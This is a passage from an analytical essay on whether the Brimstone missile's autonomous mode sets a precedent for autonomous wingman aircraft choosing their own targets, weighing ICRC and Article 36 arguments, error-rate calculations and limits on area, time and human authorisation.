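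The spread of the strikes over time and distance matters more. In a salvo, all the missiles rely on the same information and strike within moments of each other. A wingman's second attack might come an hour after the first and 100 km away, when the crew's original information is out of date. If the second attack is near the first, ambulances may have arrived and soldiers may be trying to surrender.

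At the ICRC's 2016 meeting, Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 accepted that one attack in the legal sense can include several strikes on several objects. But he argued that the law requires a human judgement for each attack, so a machine can't go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. He thought a single attack on a group of fighting vehicles might be reasonable if the commander knew the area and it had clear boundaries, but would be harder to justify as the area grew. By this standard, the salvo near Sebha could count as one attack because NATO had located the vehicles, but a patrol that hit unrelated vehicles over two hours could not.

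The ICRC divides attacks more finely, treating each selection and strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. To justify civilian harm, a commander may weigh the military benefit of several strikes together only if they belong to one finite operation, such as a raid on the radars of a single air-defence system. A commander couldn't excuse civilian harm from a wingman's strike on one truck by counting the value of every other vehicle it hit that day.

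An air force could meet Moyes's condition by requiring a new authorisation after each engagement. This takes a few seconds over a working data link, but a wingman without one would be limited to a single attack, as a missile is.

### What a person can judge in advance

The ICRC's central argument is that people have to judge an autonomous weapon's strikes before activating it, because nobody chooses the particular object it hits once it is running. The user therefore has to assess every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks people can do this only under strict limits.

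A missile crew can come close to checking every vehicle the missile might encounter. An analyst with a recent picture of the 4 km² square could look at each of the 20 civilian vehicles in it, and the scene has little time to change if the missile arrives within half a minute. Examining the patrol's 36,000 vehicles would take ten hours at one second each, five times as long as the patrol itself, so the user would have to trust the software in general instead of checking what is there.

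In an ICRC example, activating a weapon against a type of troop carrier would be an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. A commander who expected 36 false acceptances could reasonably expect at least one. The answer is less clear for the missile, with an expected 0.02, because the law sets no threshold. The ICRC adds that it would also be indiscriminate to activate the weapon without knowing whether other objects could trigger it. An air force therefore needs to know its weapon's false-acceptance rate before anyone can judge an attack, even if it keeps the rate secret.

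In a 2014 briefing for diplomats, Article 36 warned that heat-sensing anti-tank munitions might mistake a tractor, a lorry or a school bus for an armoured vehicle. It complained that outsiders couldn't check this because neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects matched the weapons' target profiles. It therefore saw little reason to trust claims that such weapons met existing law, let alone to give similar systems more authority.

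Supporters of the wingman can fairly reply that its user doesn't have to foresee everything, because a person can watch the patrol over a data link and stop it. The ICRC also wants people to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and switch them off, and it accepts self-destruction only where supervision isn't feasible. On this point, a wingman with a link does better than the original Brimstone.

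But air forces would most want a wingman to choose its own targets when an enemy is jamming its link, and then nobody can call it off. While the link works, a person could usually approve each target, and the ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse a commander from taking feasible precautions. Some attacks, such as a missile closing on a ship, happen too fast for a person to approve each target, but a wingman hunting parked tanks has more time.

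At the 2016 meeting, a participant asked what should happen if an uncrewed vehicle carrying Trophy, a system that automatically shoots down rockets fired at a tank, lost communications. The expert who had presented Trophy said that nobody should use the system where communications are unreliable, and that an operator who let it keep running after losing contact would be accountable. Jamming makes autonomy attractive for wingmen, but air forces would have to give up that autonomy if they applied the expert's answer.

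A working link doesn't guarantee good supervision either. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told a House of Lords inquiry in 2023 that the operators of air-defence systems had changed from active controllers to passive supervisors, and had apparently sometimes lost track of how the system was choosing targets. Article 36 warned that a person who presses a fire button each time a light comes on, with no other information, has no meaningful control.

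### Tanks, trucks and people

Brimstone's original software searched for armoured vehicles. These are military by nature, so a crew can usually judge them correctly before launch, but many of the vehicles a wingman might find are military only because of how someone is using them at the time.

The ICRC says a weapon that recognises the sound and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that looks for the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over could easily attack the same kind of truck carrying fleeing civilians. As with the identical pickups in Afghanistan, a better sensor doesn't help. For such a weapon, p in the formula might be close to 1 for every truck of that model, instead of one in a thousand.

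Deciding whether to attack a person is harder still, and that decision never arises with an anti-tank missile. Scharre told the Carnegie Council about a sniper team he served with on a mountaintop in Afghanistan. A girl of about five or six, with a few goats, walked around the soldiers' position and reported on them by radio to the Taliban. He believes the law would have allowed them to shoot her because she was scouting for the enemy, but nobody on the team considered it. He said a machine that followed the same reading of the law would have fired.

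An air force could give a wingman the same short list of targets. A wingman doesn't have to attack trucks or people, and the ICRC wants every autonomous weapon restricted to objects that are military by nature.

Such a list might not stay short. Ingvild Bode, of the University of Southern Denmark, and Tom Watts, of Royal Holloway, University of London, studied 24 types of loitering munition. The earliest types, such as Harpy, mainly attacked radars. In a summary of the study, Bode and Watts (2023) report that 14 of the 24 were designed to attack people, among other targets, and that manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. The early focus on clearly military objects did not limit later weapons to such targets. These figures don't show that the munitions choose human targets themselves, since most of the manufacturers say that a person approves each strike.

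### Fixed signatures and learned recognition

As far as is publicly known, Brimstone's matching rules don't change in flight. A wingman will probably carry software trained on large amounts of data, which opponents see as a difference in kind.

The ICRC's objection is strongest against a program that keeps learning while it operates. If a weapon's behaviour can change after a person activates it, the user can't predict what it will attack, and each change would need a new legal review. A program frozen before launch avoids that problem.

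A frozen program can still fail unpredictably. Ludovic Righetti, a robotics researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, told the 2016 meeting that it is very hard to predict how a complicated learned system will respond to data very different from its training examples. Engineers can usually offer only probabilities of success and failure, and those depend on how closely the tests resembled real use. Unusual inputs are common in war, from decoys to tanks hidden under branches. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) would therefore prohibit any machine learning in the targeting functions of these weapons.

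Fixed signatures fail on battlefields too, so what counts is the error rate, and how well anyone can measure it.

The missile has a clear advantage in testing. To show with 95% confidence that a false-acceptance rate is below p, testers need about 3/p civilian vehicles with no mistakes. For the assumed rate of one in 1,000, that is about 3,000 vehicles, which an air force could manage. To bring the two-hour patrol down to the missile's 0.02 expected false acceptances, the wingman's rate would have to be about one in 1.8 million, which would take about 5.4 million vehicles with no mistakes to demonstrate. Testers could use recorded radar data for much of this and easily rerun the test after each software update, but the recordings would cover only the places, weather and tricks already recorded.

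Roff surveyed more than 230 deployed weapons from the five largest arms-exporting countries and suggested that "selection" in current weapons is mostly detection, since the weapon looks for something that matches its library, though some anti-ship missiles appeared to rank the ships they found. A wingman that decides which of several targets to attack first, and whether to save its last missile for a better one, would do more than Brimstone does. Planners could avoid this by telling the wingman to attack the first valid target it meets, but then it would lose much of the advantage of being an aircraft.

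### Practice and principle

The precedent argument also depends on what states accepted when they accepted the missile. Britain's use of the autonomous mode near Sebha is equally consistent with a broad principle, that a machine may choose its own targets, and a narrow one, that missiles may search for a few seconds and divide up a group of armoured vehicles that people have already found. The narrow principle fits the rest of the record better because it also explains why commanders in Afghanistan withheld the mode.

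A state can also tolerate a practice without accepting any principle behind it. Germany, Poland and Belgium may have done so when they bought Brimstone, apparently without debating its autonomous mode. In international law, a practice helps to create a customary rule only if states also accept it as law. Bode, in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, distinguishes state practice in this formal sense from the everyday practices of designing and using weapons, which can change what governments and armed forces regard as normal without changing the law.

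Governments do cite state practice, however. Watts quotes a 2020 American statement that there has been "substantial State practice in using autonomous functions and features in weapon systems for decades". This helps supporters, but "functions and features" covers nearly everything from navigation to automatic guns that defend ships. The United States did not say there that states have accepted armed aircraft that choose what to attack.

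British doctrine distinguished between aircraft and missiles. A Ministry of Defence publication on air power, last updated in November 2022, stated that the country "does not possess armed autonomous aircraft systems, and has no intention of developing them". By then the RAF had owned a missile with an autonomous mode for 17 years. The statement was narrower than it seems, because the ministry had long reserved the word "autonomous" for machines with something like human understanding. Even so, it is difficult to argue that Britain had already accepted armed autonomous aircraft in principle while it was denying any intention to develop them.

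Bode and Watts explain the missile's influence differently, arguing that states can establish a norm without ever deciding to. Engineers add a sensor that can pick targets, armed forces get used to supervising it, and officials start to describe the arrangement as ordinary. Later weapons then look like small steps from what already exists. In their study of loitering munitions, they conclude that this process has set "important and problematic precedents" for what counts as acceptable human control, and that nobody has openly acknowledged or scrutinised those precedents. They reached a similar conclusion about air defences in an earlier study, according to a summary by the University of Southern Denmark (2021). Bode's AutoNorms project, as described by CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, also counts guided missiles among the weapons whose long use has this effect.

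Al Carns's interview in May 2026 fits this pattern. He mentioned existing British missiles while arguing for the option of taking humans out of the process. No British government had presented Brimstone to the public as a step towards autonomous aircraft, but 21 years after it entered service, the missile's abilities helped make that option sound familiar.

One weakness in the evidence is that Bode and Watts rely on public sources, many of them from manufacturers. Watts also told the Lords that outsiders generally can't verify whether an operator authorises a strike. For example, STM, the maker of the Turkish Kargu-2, had advertised autonomous and manual modes. After a UN panel appeared to report in 2021 that the weapon had attacked people in Libya autonomously, STM insisted that an operator fully controls its missions. Norms also don't move only towards less control. Bode (2025) writes that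 several international initiatives now recognise the need for sufficient human control as a principle.

Even if Bode and Watts are right about how people come to accept a practice, it doesn't follow that the practice is acceptable. If anything, their account weakens the precedent argument, because a precedent that nobody examined carries less authority than one that governments debated and approved.

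If the missile and the wingman are alike in every respect that matters, and it would be wrong to let the wingman pick its own targets, then the missile needs tighter limits. Bode and Watts object that diplomats discussing existing weapons usually treat current practice as "best practice", although it can also show what states should prohibit.

Brimstone could meet most of the ICRC's proposed treaty rules, as it could most of the UN draft's. But the ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to places where no civilians or civilian objects are present. That would rule out the missile attack in the calculation above, since there were 20 civilian vehicles in the square. Crews could still have fired at a column in empty desert. Whether they could have fired at Sebha would depend on what was around the vehicles, which the RAF never published.

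Limits can be tightened in stages, as they were for landmines. States restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, and in 1997 most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

### A wingman with a missile's limits

Between these positions is a third, that a wingman may have the same authority as a missile if the same limits apply to it. In its plainest form, using the numbers from the examples, it looks like this:

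| Limit | Brimstone, autonomous mode | Wingman with a missile's limits | Wingman on patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area searched per decision | 4 km² | 4 km² | 7,200 km² |
| Longest gap between decision and strike | Under 30 seconds | Under 30 seconds | Two hours |
| Strikes per decision | One per missile, up to 12 in a salvo | One | One for each weapon on board |
| Targets | Armoured vehicles | Armoured vehicles | Whatever planners allow |
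| If someone needs to stop it | Impossible in the original version | Data link; permission to attack expires after 30 seconds | Data link, while it works |
| Expected false acceptances | 0.02 | 0.02 | 36 |

No government appears to have adopted this as a rule. The ICRC comes closest in principle, because its limits depend on what a weapon does and would apply equally to missiles and aircraft. But those limits are stricter than Brimstone's, so they would not allow a wingman to do everything the missile has done.

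In 2014 the group Article 36 used Brimstone as an example of controlling a weapon by limiting its search to a small area and a short time. It reasoned that a commander who knows the area can judge what else the weapon might hit if the search is brief. That reasoning would also cover a wingman kept to similar limits, although the group was not endorsing one. Its main demand was for meaningful human control over every individual attack.

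BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) compares a machine to a junior operator with limited authority. The company builds uncrewed aircraft, so it has an interest in the outcome. In its design, separate software with fixed rules checks every action the machine proposes against rules of engagement, geographical boundaries and human authorisation. In the company's imagined mission, the drones find a target, plan the strike and then wait for a person to authorise it. This is stricter than Brimstone's autonomous mode, in which the missile chooses its own target.

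Fixed software checks can reliably establish whether an aircraft is inside a boundary, how long ago somebody gave permission and how many missiles it has fired. Checking whether the object on the radar is a tank or a bus is harder, because that is the uncertain judgement the limits are meant to contain. This is a good reason to rely on limits of area, time and number, which don't depend on correct recognition.

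Bode and Watts recommend that states keep a person directly assessing each targeting decision in real time, both for loitering munitions and for other weapons that use similar technology. A wingman that only matched the missile's limits would not meet that standard.

Some supporters of autonomous wingmen would object for the opposite reason, that a wingman limited to searching 4 km² for half a minute does little that a missile can't already do. It could still approach from a better angle, look again before firing and bring its weapon home. But it could not spend an hour out of communication hunting for hidden launchers, which is much of the reason militaries want wingmen.

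A pilot could try to get round the limits by approving one small square after another. Covering the patrol's 7,200 km² would take 1,800 approvals in two hours, or one every four seconds. Each approval would comply with the limits, but nobody could judge a square that quickly, so the rule would also need to limit how fast one person may approve them.

A more flexible version would limit the risk instead of the area. If a wingman's software wrongly accepted only one civilian vehicle in a million, it could search 4,000 km² before the expected number of false acceptances reached the missile's 0.02. This would reward better software and, in principle, treat missiles and wingmen alike. But testers would need about three million vehicles without a mistake to demonstrate that rate, and the person in charge still couldn't assess every possible strike over 4,000 km², which the ICRC requires. There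 would also be pressure to relax the limits every time a manufacturer claimed a lower error rate. Article 36 warned in 2014 that claims of better sensors and programming could let weapons operate "over ever wider areas for longer periods of time".
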